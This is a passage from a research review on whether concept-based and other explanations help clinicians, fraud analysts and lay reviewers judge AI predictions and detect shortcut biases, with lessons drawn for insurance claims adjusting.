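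When the doctor and the system both diagnosed melanoma, trust tended to be higher if their reasons overlapped more, but the correlation was only 0.23. When both diagnosed a nevus, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.10). The researchers suspect that this was due to the criterion "melanoma simulator", meaning a nevus that looks like a melanoma. One annotator had chosen it for most of the nevi, so it became the system's most common reason for diagnosing a nevus, and many participants disagreed with it. The criterion also mostly restates the diagnosis instead of giving a reason for it.

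Doctors' trust in the AI depended far more on whether its diagnosis matched theirs than on whether its reasons did. Their trust averaged 7.6 when the diagnoses matched and 4.8 when they didn't.

The average overlap between the criteria chosen by a doctor and by the system was 0.27, almost the same as the 0.28 between two doctors. Chanda and colleagues take this as a sign that the system reasons much as clinicians do, but 0.28 is low. Two specialists who look at the same lesion and choose from the same list mostly pick different criteria, so a dermatologist who sees an unexpected criterion has little reason to conclude that the diagnosis is wrong.

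Doctors also made little use of the system's stated certainty. Their average trust was 6.95 when the system reported strong evidence for at least one criterion and 6.96 when it did not.

### The eye-tracking study

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested a revised system on 76 dermatologists while tracking their eye movements. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas, while shown the AI's diagnosis. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same images while also shown the criteria and outlines. The study had no phase without AI.

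Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. The gain of 2.8 percentage points was significant (*p* = 0.013) but amounted to less than half an image per doctor. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The 51 who took part online through a webcam gained 3.2 points and the 25 who wore a dedicated eye tracker on site gained 2.3, but this second gain was not significant in such a small group.

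The researchers counted fixations, the brief pauses of the eyes on one spot:

| | Doctor and AI agreed | Doctor and AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI diagnosis | 14.2 | 19.6 |
| AI diagnosis with criteria | 16.7 | 22.7 |

Chanda and colleagues suggest that doctors examine a case more deeply when they disagree with the AI. That is plausible, but a difficult lesion could cause both the disagreement and the closer examination. Explanations made little difference to this pattern: when doctors disagreed with the AI, they made 38% more fixations without explanations and 36% more with them. Fixations rose overall when explanations were shown, but this may only be because there was more on the screen to look at. On images the AI got wrong, the number of fixations did not differ significantly with and without explanations, so there is no sign that the explanations prompted doctors to look harder at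 the AI's mistakes.

Eye movements also can't show what a doctor was thinking. A doctor who looks repeatedly at an outlined area may be checking the criterion or trying to understand it.

### Why did only the second study find a gain in accuracy?

Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons for the different results. In the eye-tracking study, doctors only had to give a diagnosis, whereas those in the earlier study also rated their confidence and trust. The new system was more accurate, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on its internal test images. It also displayed only its highest-confidence explanation, while the earlier one could display several, including some with weak evidence. A single well-supported criterion is easier to check and more likely to be right. This fits Ramaswamy and colleagues' finding that people overlook more concepts in longer lists.

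Familiarity could also have helped, since some of the dermatologists had probably seen this kind of explanation before. Both studies rewarded participants by crediting them in the article, and more than 30 of the clinicians credited in 2025 had also been credited in 2024.

The new network links the criteria to the diagnosis more loosely than before, so a closer link cannot explain why the doctors did better with its explanations. The researchers gave it separate outputs for the diagnosis and the criteria so that they could train it on images without annotated criteria. The diagnosis no longer depends on counting criteria, so the network could diagnose melanoma without detecting two of them, and the criteria it reports are less certain to be its actual reasons.

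The difference between the gains of 0.9 and 2.8 points could also easily be chance, since both have wide margins of error. Together, the two studies suggest that the criteria add roughly one and a half points over the diagnosis alone. Even this gain could partly reflect practice, because the explanations came last in both studies.

The studies also differ on who benefits. In the 2024 study, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the technique used to take these images, tended to gain slightly more from the criteria. Those who rarely used it did best with the AI's diagnosis alone and lost the most accuracy when the criteria appeared. The later study found no link with experience, but it measured years in dermatology instead of familiarity with dermoscopy. Reviewers probably need to know what "polymorphous vessels" look like for the term to help them.

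### When the vocabulary does not fit the task

A medical term can still be too broad to be useful. In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) asked five experienced gastroenterologists about explanations for a model that labels images of the digestive tract normal or abnormal. The explanations used two named concepts, "polyp" and "instrument". "Abnormal, because polyp" gives a specialist very little information. The study suggests that more specialised concepts, such as the surface structure of a polyp, might help doctors to characterise what they see.

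The doctors saw ordinary heatmaps, class-level TCAV scores, heatmaps made for each concept with concept relevance propagation (CRP), and two kinds of overview of the model's prototypes. Four of the five were open to explanations but disagreed about which kind. One preferred ordinary heatmaps because they were easy to read, while another wanted several methods combined. A third thought the choice should depend on the task, with ordinary heatmaps for finding an abnormality and concept heatmaps for characterising it. The doctor who wanted no explanations during procedures thought they would be more useful to scientists.

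Storås and colleagues conclude that the explanations are not ready for clinical use but can help developers. The study collected opinions and did not test whether the explanations changed anyone's diagnosis.

It also shows why doctors' approval is weak evidence that an explanation is sound. Doctors generally responded well to the TCAV scores, and one considered them useful for checking whether the model relied on the right patterns. The scores indicated that instruments had no significant influence on the model, but the CRP heatmaps suggested that instruments pushed it towards predicting "normal". When the researchers pasted instruments into images that had none, the model's accuracy on abnormal images fell from 94.3% to 78.3%. The TCAV scores were falsely reassuring in this case, which illustrates how flawed concept vectors can mislead.

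### Ten clinicians, ten different responses

Nicolson's thesis includes a study in which the explanations didn't use medical terms. The journal version is *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025). Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated the age of foetuses from 65 ultrasound images of the head, first alone, then with an AI estimate, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanation highlighted parts of the image and showed similar parts of training images, with the message "this looks like that".

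The average error fell from 23.5 days without AI to 15.7 with the AI's estimate and 14.3 with the explanation. The improvement from 15.7 to 14.3 days was not statistically significant. A paired calculation from the ten published changes gives a 95% confidence interval from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. The AI alone had an average error of 9.4 days.

Individual results varied much more than the averages suggest. Adding the explanation reduced the error for six clinicians and increased it for four. The table shows four of the ten, with letter labels added here.

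| Clinician | Change in average error | Agreement with the AI | Opinion of the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.1 days lower | 49% to 98% | Showed where the model was looking and increased trust |
| B | 7.1 days lower | 29% to 37% | Suggested where to look, but was sometimes far off |
| C | 0.4 days higher | 100% both times | Not very useful, since proof of accuracy would be enough |
| D | 4.4 days higher | 97% to 69% | Caused a loss of interest, so D stopped revealing the predictions |

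Clinicians who called the explanations helpful tended to improve, but this may be because they followed the AI more closely, not because they understood the images better. The AI was much more accurate than the clinicians, so those who relied on it more usually improved, as A did, and those who relied on it less usually got worse, as D did. Nothing the researchers recorded beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit.

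Nicolson and colleagues judge whether reliance is appropriate by comparing the AI's estimate with the clinician's own first estimate. Suppose a foetus is 26 weeks old, the clinician first estimates 30 weeks and the AI estimates 27. The AI is closer, so moving towards its estimate is appropriate and ignoring it is under-reliance. If the clinician had first estimated 26, moving towards 27 would be over-reliance. With explanations, over-reliance fell from 12% to 10% of estimates and under-reliance from 22% to 20%, according to Nicolson's thesis. Appropriate reliance rose from 66% to 69%, but the increase was not significant.

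The thesis also reports that explanations reduced trust, but the more cautious journal article reports no significant change. In both, Nicolson suspects that some clinicians lost trust because the explanations didn't match how they judged the images themselves. Sonographers normally measure the head and compare the result with a growth chart, and one participant complained that the highlighted areas were often unrelated to the image under review. However, the study had no group that received explanations in familiar terms, so it can't show that those would have worked better. Estimating age by eye was also new to the participants, which may have made them more willing to defer to the AI.

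Clinicians say they want explanations that match their thinking. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, an interview study, one senior doctor said that, given a plausible explanation, "obviously I would have to rethink". But as in claims work, a wrong prediction can also come with a plausible explanation.

### How often do explanations help doctors reject bad advice?

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 healthcare professionals. Nineteen examined explanations of any kind, and 13 of those measured their effect on performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two.

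Few of the studies show what happened when the AI was wrong. In three, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In two others, clinicians trusted the AI less when its wrong advice came with an explanation. Jackson and colleagues consider this desirable because it could lead clinicians to reject more of that advice, but clinicians can trust the AI less and still accept its advice. The review therefore has more direct evidence that explanations increase over-reliance than that they reduce it, although three studies are too few to settle the matter.

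Explanations improved overall performance in five studies, but in two of those they also made wrong advice more persuasive, as they did in one other study. When an AI is usually right, average accuracy can rise even if reviewers accept more of its wrong advice.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another scoping review, found 11 studies out of 57 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. One factor that helped was explanations that fitted clinical reasoning. But three of the 11 studies also reported problems such as over-reliance or confirmation bias, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or clinicians were short of time.

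Counting studies this way gives a small experiment as much weight as a large one. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, only two took place in real clinical settings, and 12 used simulated AI whose advice the researchers controlled.

### What carries over to insurance claims

The melanoma studies suggest that claims adjusters would benefit mainly from the prediction itself, and that a well-chosen concept might add a little. They also suggest showing one well-supported reason before a long list, though an adjuster deciding on split liability would need at least one reason for each driver.

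A shared vocabulary won't make adjusters agree on reasons. Dermatologists have established criteria, but they still mostly chose different ones for the same lesion. An insurer should find out how often two adjusters give the same reason before treating a mismatch between an adjuster and the AI as an error by either.

Reasons also matter more in insurance claims than in medicine. If a dermatologist removes a melanoma after naming the wrong criterion, the patient still benefits, but an adjuster who reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason may have to defend that reason to a claimant or in court. None of the medical studies scored whether the doctors' final reasons were sound, so they can't show whether explanations help people justify decisions. An adjuster who has to record a reason in the file may just copy the concept on the screen.

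Higher confidence is also riskier where mistakes rarely come to light. A dermatologist who was wrong about a mole she removed can learn of it from the pathology report. An adjuster may hear of a mistake only if someone disputes the decision, and even then the parties may settle without establishing what happened. The insurer's past liability decisions don't provide an independent check as a biopsy does, because they may contain the same biases as the AI trained on them.

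Without a reference answer, an insurer can measure how often adjusters follow the AI but not how often they are right to do so. The insurer could have several senior adjusters independently decide a sample of claims without AI, then use the claims on which they agree as a test set. It could then count over-reliance much as the melanoma researchers did. But the test set would leave out disputed claims, where adjusters are most likely to want help.

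## Do reviewers notice when a model relies on the wrong thing?

A reviewer can catch two kinds of error. The model can make a wrong prediction, such as "liable" for a driver who did nothing wrong, or a correct prediction for a bad reason. As examples of the second kind, *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its master's cues, and an image classifier that recognised a horse partly by a watermark in the corner of the photograph.

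Experiments that score final decisions, like those with sparrows and moles, measure only whether people catch wrong predictions. A classifier that recognizes horses by a watermark can be right every time until it is given a photo of a horse without one. Until then, the explanation is the only part of the display that could alert a reviewer to the problem.

### Rating a railway-danger classifier

Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, asked 33 people to judge an AI by its reasons as well as its answers. Each participant saw 60 photographs of people near railway tracks, which a simulated AI had labelled "dangerous" or "not dangerous", and said whether the label was correct. They then saw five image snippets illustrating the concept the AI had supposedly detected. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job, described the concept in a few words and explained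 their rating.

Müller chose the snippets by hand to control how they matched the photograph. The table describes the snippets for a photograph of someone walking on the tracks, but the ratings are averages over all photographs.

| Type of explanation | What the five snippets show | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalisation | People on tracks, doing various things | 54.8 |
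| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation | People walking, but not always on tracks | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People in similar clothing, with no tracks | 31.9 |

Participants rated the AI much lower when the snippets got the person's relation to the tracks wrong. But they rated a sensible generalisation, such as grouping walking and standing on the tracks together, no better than a systematic mistake, such as taking walking for standing. The generalisation arguably still captures what makes the scene dangerous.

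Müller suggests that participants may not have noticed the actions, or may have assumed that the snippets should be as alike as possible. Almost all their comments about differences between snippets were criticisms, and nobody complained that a concept matched the photograph too closely. The precise snippets may also have had the right amount of variety already, since they showed different people in different places.

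The irrelevant snippets come closest to showing a model that relies on the wrong thing. All five shared a detail such as blue jeans or an umbrella, but only 41.9% of participants' descriptions mentioned such a detail. Some participants just wrote "person". The low ratings show that participants knew something was wrong, but they often didn't name what the AI was supposedly using.

Ratings also depended strongly on whether participants agreed with the AI's answer:

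| Participant's view of the AI's answer | Precise snippets | Irrelevant snippets |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with "dangerous" | 90.8 | 44.3 |
| Agreed with "not dangerous" | 86.5 | 50.5 |
| Disagreed with "dangerous" | 40.7 | 18.3 |
| Disagreed with "not dangerous" | 33.1 | 14.4 |

An AI that gave the "right" answer because of someone's clothes scored higher than one that gave the "wrong" answer for relevant reasons. Müller doesn't report a test of this comparison, but it suggests that people forgive a bad reason more easily than a bad answer. That may be fair for a single photograph, but an AI that judges danger by clothing will make a lot of mistakes over many photographs.

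### When the background repeats

Müller had not told participants that very similar snippets can be a warning sign. In the follow-up, Müller and Klausing used a video to tell all 59 participants that too much similarity raises doubts about whether the AI will recognise other images.

In each of 128 trials, participants saw a photograph, the AI's decision and five other images that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way, and again rated the AI from 0 to 100. Three features were relevant to the danger: the person's distance from the tracks, the direction they faced and what they were doing. The background was irrelevant because all the images came from one railway testing site and their backgrounds differed only superficially. Each feature matched the photograph either in all five images or in only two or three.

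If an AI ignores the background, the images that activate it should have various backgrounds. If all five images share a background, the AI has probably used it. A reviewer who follows this logic should give a lower rating when the background repeats.

| Feature | Rating when kept the same | Rating when varied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
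| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 |

The difference for the background was not significant and was in the wrong direction. An average near zero could come from two groups with opposite preferences, so Müller and Klausing also looked at individuals, counting a difference of at least five points as a preference. Forty people had no preference, 14 preferred the background to repeat, and only five (8.5%) preferred it to vary.

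Müller and Klausing distinguish overfitting, where an AI uses an irrelevant feature in addition to the relevant ones, from a shortcut, where it uses the irrelevant feature instead. When all the relevant features matched, participants didn't care whether the background repeated. When distance varied, they gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same, so they rewarded the pattern that a shortcut would produce. Perhaps they wanted at least something to match. They may also have answered the easier question of whether the background matters to danger, and ignored it because it doesn't.

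Ratings of how well the AI did its job can't show whether participants noticed the repeated background, since some may have noticed it and decided that it did no harm. However, the experiment made the repetition unusually obvious by placing all the images on one screen. In real use, the images might share only something subtler, such as sunny weather or a rural setting.

### Do explanations help people find a planted bias?

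Müller and Klausing cite several earlier studies as evidence that concept-based explanations can help people detect biases. The studies support a narrower conclusion.

In the black-border experiment by Achtibat and colleagues, participants knew in advance which cue to check. Concept explanations worked best there but got the lowest clarity ratings, so perceived clarity was a poor guide to usefulness.

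Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when people don't know what to look for. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants assessed classifiers of dog breeds, some of which relied on a planted cue such as a text tag, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend each for use. The researchers warned only one group about possible cues. These are the median ratings for classifiers that relied on one:

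| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Concept scores led people to reject a flawed classifier only if they had been warned. Without a warning, explanations made people somewhat less enthusiastic about it, but the typical answer was still neutral.

TCAV can miss a model's reliance on the wrong thing because someone has to choose which concepts to test. Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to estimate bone age from hand x-rays after pasting a hospital tag onto every training image from one age group. TCAV could detect the network's reliance on the tag when "tag" was among the concepts tested. The scores for anatomical concepts, such as the wrist, did not differ significantly from those of a sound network, so a doctor who saw only these scores would have seen no sign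 of the problem. TCAV was also poor at detecting reliance on a blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it.

ACE does not reliably avoid the problem, even though it finds its own concepts by cutting images into segments. Its segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for a striped pattern and the blur.

The third study tested heatmaps rather than concepts. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues used a network that told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's predictions and explanations, then predicted its answers for seven new images without explanations. Fel and colleagues later ran the same test with two concept-based methods, ACE and their own CRAFT.

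| Explanation during training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% |
| ACE | 68.8% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 97.3% | 95.5% |

CRAFT's result is the best evidence that concepts can make a bias visible to people. The figures for no explanation and for heatmaps come from the earlier study, so participants were not randomly assigned to see CRAFT or a heatmap, but the gap is large. *VisionLogic* (2025) reports that a newer concept-based method did significantly better than CRAFT on the husky task.

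The bias was easier to find in this task than it would be in ordinary review, because the network had misclassified half of the images. Even without an explanation, a husky in the snow labeled "wolf" is a strong clue that the network is relying on something other than the animal. Reviewers see few such errors when a model is usually right. Explanations didn't help on a harder task with two species of fox that the network often confused. People who had seen CRAFT's explanations predicted the network's answers correctly 49% to 57% of the time, compared with 59% to 62% for those who had seen none.

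Reviewers can also predict a model's answers without objecting to how it reaches them. Someone who learns that the model answers "wolf" when a picture contains snow can get a perfect score for predicting its answers without considering this a fault.

### Comparing pictures with predictions

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, asked whether people need an explanation method to find a bias. They created pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, which are built from blocks and differ in leg position. In the training pictures, colour and block shape were correlated with species in some cases. The researchers changed one attribute at a time and confirmed that the network used leg position most, then colour, then shape. Changes to the background or the animal's posture had no consistent effect.

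They recruited 240 people and analysed the answers of 192. Each person saw one of three displays:

- **Sorted pictures:** 50 images in five columns, from those the network was very certain were Peeky to those it was very certain were Stretchy.
- **Concepts:** rows of example images with a region highlighted in each.
- **Counterfactuals:** images that changed step by step as the network's prediction shifted from one species to the other.

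Participants then marked five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the network. The table shows how many were right.

| Attribute | Did the network use it? | Sorted pictures | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour | Yes | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Yes | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | No | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
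| Posture | No | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| Average | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Guessing would give 50%, so people who saw concepts did worse than chance on every attribute. About 81% of them thought the network used the background, which it didn't. Many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently, but the highlighted regions often included the whole animal. An animal's colour and shape also occupy the same pixels, so highlighting a region can't show which one matters.

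The comparison put concept-based explanations at a disadvantage. Sixt and colleagues designed the pictures to challenge existing methods and expected the concept group to do worse. The concepts were only weakly correlated with the network's output (0.21 to 0.34). The network's activations could also be negative, so the researchers could not use the non-negative factorisation that had produced the most recognisable concepts in earlier work. Better concepts might well have done better, but a reviewer would not easily know that these were poor.

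Sorting pictures by the network's prediction takes little effort and worked well, except for colour. Some participants ruled out colour as soon as they saw a blue animal of each species, although colour influenced the network's predictions without determining them. An insurer could do the same by sorting past claims by the model's score and reading those with the highest and lowest scores.

Sixt and colleagues also report that people in their pilot studies judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Ratings like those in the railway and dog-breed experiments may therefore understate how many people notice a bias.

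### Why some biases are easier to spot

Müller and Klausing suggest that the earlier studies used cues an explanation could isolate, such as a watermark. If CRAFT shows a patch of snow as a reason for "wolf", the patch looks wrong by itself. A railway background always appears with a person and the tracks, so no single image looks wrong, and the reviewer has to compare several images, work out what repeats and realise that the repetition is a bad sign.

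This would explain much of the difference between the results, including the trouble people had with overlapping colour and shape. It can't be the whole explanation, because in the study by Adebayo and colleagues, people without a warning didn't reject the classifiers even though a text tag is easy to isolate. None of these experiments tested the idea directly by presenting the same bias in both forms.

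### A repair shop in every highlight

Insurance claims could easily contain the harder kind of bias. A model might, for example, flag inflated repair bills. Given a new claim, it predicts "inflated", displays the concept "repairs don't match the accident", and highlights one passage from the file. Below this, it shows passages from four past claims that activated the concept most strongly.

| Claim | Highlighted passage |
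|---|---|
| New claim | Harrow Lane Motors quoted for a door, a sill and a wheel arch after a light scrape. |
| Past claim 1 | Harrow Lane Motors replaced both headlights after the car was hit from behind. |
| Past claim 2 | The driver reported a broken mirror. Harrow Lane Motors billed for a bonnet. |
| Past claim 3 | Harrow Lane Motors quoted for four doors after a bump at walking pace. |
| Past claim 4 | The invoice from Harrow Lane Motors includes an airbag that never went off. |

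Each passage fits the concept, so an adjuster who checks them one by one will agree with all five. But all five also name the same shop. The model may have learned to recognise mismatched repairs, the shop's name, or both, and the display would look the same in each case. The railway study's results suggest that few adjusters would think less of the model because of the repetition.

An adjuster who notices the repair shop's name also needs to know how common it is among past claims with mismatched repairs. If the shop handled one in ten of those claims, the chance that four picked at random would all name it is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. If it is the main repair shop in town and handled seven in ten, the chance is 0.7⁴, or about 24%, so the repetition means little.

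Reviewers can't tell from a concept's name what the model is actually detecting. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that concept activation vectors often detect their concept accurately while relying heavily on something that tends to accompany it. The vector for "repairs don't match the accident" could therefore mostly be detecting Harrow Lane Motors. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes a study in which users mark spurious concepts for removal, but reviewers couldn't mark the shop here because it isn't listed as a concept.

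The insurer can test whether the model relies on the shop's name by adding it to claims from other shops that the model had classified as normal. The share that switch to "inflated" is what Adebayo and colleagues call the "spurious score". If 176 of 200 claims switch, the score is 0.88. Adebayo and colleagues treat a score above 0.85 as reliance on the cue and one below 0.1 as a sign that the model is sound. At a score of 0.3, 60 of the 200 customers would still come under suspicion because of the shop's name.

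Someone has to suspect the shop before running this test. If the display showed only the passage from the new claim, the repetition would be spread over weeks and several adjusters, and perhaps nobody would see enough of it to become suspicious. Software can search for such patterns across many explanations at once. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a system that does this for sound recordings. The system clearly identified three of the four shortcuts the classifiers had learned and raised no false alarms, but it described the fourth, wind noise, only as a continuous sound.

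A similar system for insurance claims could report that "Harrow Lane Motors" appears in most of the highlighted passages, but it couldn't determine whether that is a problem. If the shop has a record of padding its bills, a fraud investigator may consider the name a fair reason to look more closely, but an adjuster deciding what to pay would still have to compare the repairs with the accident.

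## Why do explanations persuade reviewers, and which designs make them check?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why explanations persuade people without much scrutiny. People may skim them, and an adjuster who doesn't read the highlights won't become suspicious of a repair shop that appears in every one. They may also judge explanations by whether they fit an opinion they already hold, or take the presence of a reason as a sign that the AI is competent. Most of the evidence concerns feature attributions and similar examples, so it is less certain how far it applies to concepts.

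### How much do people read?

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, compared formats of explanation and found that many participants barely looked at the explanations. The task was to judge from a table of grades, debts and family background whether a university student would drop out. Participants answered, saw the AI's suggestion, and answered again. In most groups, the suggestion came with an explanation of which table entries had mattered. The AI judged 11 of the 15 students correctly. The analysis covers 283 people.

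The researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations, telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction. In 45% of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation.

People were still taking the task seriously. Final answers given in under two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those that took over 20 seconds, presumably because hard cases take longer. People mostly seem to have skipped explanations they didn't need, since they took about half as long over the final answer when the AI agreed with their first one. The hidden instruction came with the easiest student to judge, for whom the AI agreed with everyone's first answer.

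Human review can fail when the reviewer and the AI make the same mistake. If an adjuster's first impression is "liable" and the AI wrongly predicts the same, she has little reason to read the explanation, even if it contains a clue that the prediction is wrong.

Spending longer on an explanation didn't make people much more selective either. People took about four times as long with text explanations as with a suggestion alone, and their odds of switching to the AI's answer when it disagreed with them were 6.5 times as high. Among people with no experience of AI, those who saw the text switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. Among those with experience, the figures were 51% and 37%. The researchers added the text explanations in a second round with a different AI model, so the format may not account for the whole effect.

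### Comparing the explanation with intuition

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud as they worked with an AI. Half guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Participants overrode the AI when they already felt sure of another answer, when the explanation gave a reason they disagreed with, or when something suggested the AI was unreliable on that kind of case. Otherwise, they tended to go along with the AI.

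Participants had first judged the same 16 cases alone, so the researchers knew which first answers were correct. The AI was wrong on six of the cases. When it contradicted a correct first answer, participants who saw feature attributions still gave the right answer only 13 out of 31 times. One participant complained that the coloured words made them "think less".

Examples worked better, with 24 right answers in 38 such cases. These explanations showed the two most similar cases from the training data, with the AI's prediction and the correct answer for each. They may have helped by showing participants where the AI had made mistakes on similar cases. In the published counts, when the AI was wrong and had also misjudged both similar cases, participants gave the right answer 20 times out of 23. When it was wrong but had judged both similar cases correctly, they did so only 9 times out of 33.

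The warning was unusually reliable in this experiment because no correct prediction came with two misjudged examples. In ordinary use, some correct predictions would, and reviewers might then reject them. The study also had no group that saw only the prediction, and most participants knew a lot about machine learning.

### Is any reason enough?

People notice when an explanation is missing but may be satisfied with an empty one, according to psychological research by Langer and colleagues described in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025). *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues from experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people that readers take long, fluent explanations as a sign of expertise.

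Professional fraud analysts were less easily persuaded. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with the fraud-detection company Feedzai in which three analysts reviewed real online payments. They could approve a payment, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. Depending on the condition, they saw the payment data alone, the data and the AI's risk score, or the data, the score and the six features that had supposedly influenced the score most. Two conditions used fake explanations, made of random features or irrelevant ones such as the last two digits of an internet address.

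Each condition covered 500 payments, of which about 15% were fraudulent. The researchers measured how much revenue the analysts' mistakes would cost. Approving a fraudulent payment of $100 counted as a loss of $300, and declining a legitimate one as a loss of $80.

| Condition | Seconds per payment | Revenue lost | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 79.2 | 9.5% | 48.6% |
| Data and score | 51.3 | 8.9% | 49.3% |
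| With TreeSHAP | 67.3 | 9.7% | 38.4% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 65.6 | 10.0% | 40.5% |
| With LIME | 57.7 | 11.6% | 38.7% |
| With random features | 56.3 | 9.0% | 38.7% |
| With irrelevant features | 62.2 | 9.7% | 29.9% |

The score saved the analysts time. Adding explanations reduced that saving and did not significantly improve any measure of their decisions. The analysts caught less fraud with explanations, but this could be chance, since there were only about 75 frauds per condition.

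Their confidence changed more than their decisions did. They felt sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and of 27% to 36% with the genuine explanations. With the fakes, confidence fell back to about the level for the score alone. The analysts could therefore tell a sensible explanation from a silly one, and it was the sensible ones that made them more confident. But they decided no better with them. (The conditions came in a fixed order, with the fakes last, so practice could explain some of the rise in confidence but hardly the fall.)

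*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier Feedzai experiment with the same analysts, in which explanations helped more. Seeing the score alone made the analysts faster but much less accurate, and adding explanations recovered part of the lost accuracy. The analysts were still most accurate with no AI at all. In that experiment, half the payments were fraudulent, every mistake counted equally, and the analysts couldn't refer a payment to a colleague. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that these differences in design explain the conflicting results. The later design is closer to the analysts' real work, but three people are too few to show how analysts in general would respond.

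### Highlights that people found helpful

People can also like an explanation that makes their decisions worse. In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a stand-in for the task of matching papers submitted to a conference with suitable reviewers. They gave 271 people recruited online a short summary and three news articles, and asked which article it summarised. An AI scored how well each article matched the summary. On the 12 hard questions, the highest-scoring article was correct only a third of the time.

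With the scores alone, people answered 46.6% of the hard questions correctly. Adding highlights from SHAP, which mark the words that raised or lowered the score, reduced this to 35.2%, barely better than guessing. Highlighting key sentences chosen by a summarising program reduced it to 36.7%. Both drops were statistically significant. Yet most people in every group that saw highlights said they had helped.

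In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023) summarise this as people becoming more confident while making worse decisions. The experimenters asked participants about helpfulness and didn't measure confidence, so the fraud study is better evidence about confidence.

One kind of highlight did improve accuracy, to 58.6%, and cut the time per hard question from 41.7 to 32.9 seconds. For each sentence of the summary, it marked the three most similar sentences in each article. In the researchers' example, a story about a volcano, only the correct article mentioned rising rivers. The similarity highlights marked that detail clearly, but the SHAP highlights did not.

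The successful highlights helped people find what they needed to compare and were not meant to explain the AI's score. A sentence highlighted under "ran a red light" could help an adjuster in the same way if it bears on the question she has to answer. But if the model relied on an irrelevant sentence, a faithful highlight would draw her attention to it. Selective explanations involve the same conflict between helping with the case and showing what the model did.

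### Why predicting the AI is a poor substitute

Many experiments ask people to predict an AI's answers, on the assumption that this shows whether they understand it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared this task with real decisions. The question was whether fat made up at least a given share of the nutrients on a plate of food. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, explained its answers by showing either four similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

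In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people decided about the food themselves, 65 of them with explanations. Everyone who got explanations saw both kinds.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Predicting the AI: correct overall | 64% | 64% |
| Deciding: trust, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
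| Deciding: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Performance did not differ on the prediction task, but people making real decisions did significantly worse with the ingredient list when the AI was wrong. They still trusted the list more, and 63% preferred it. A designer relying only on the prediction task and a satisfaction survey would have missed the problem.

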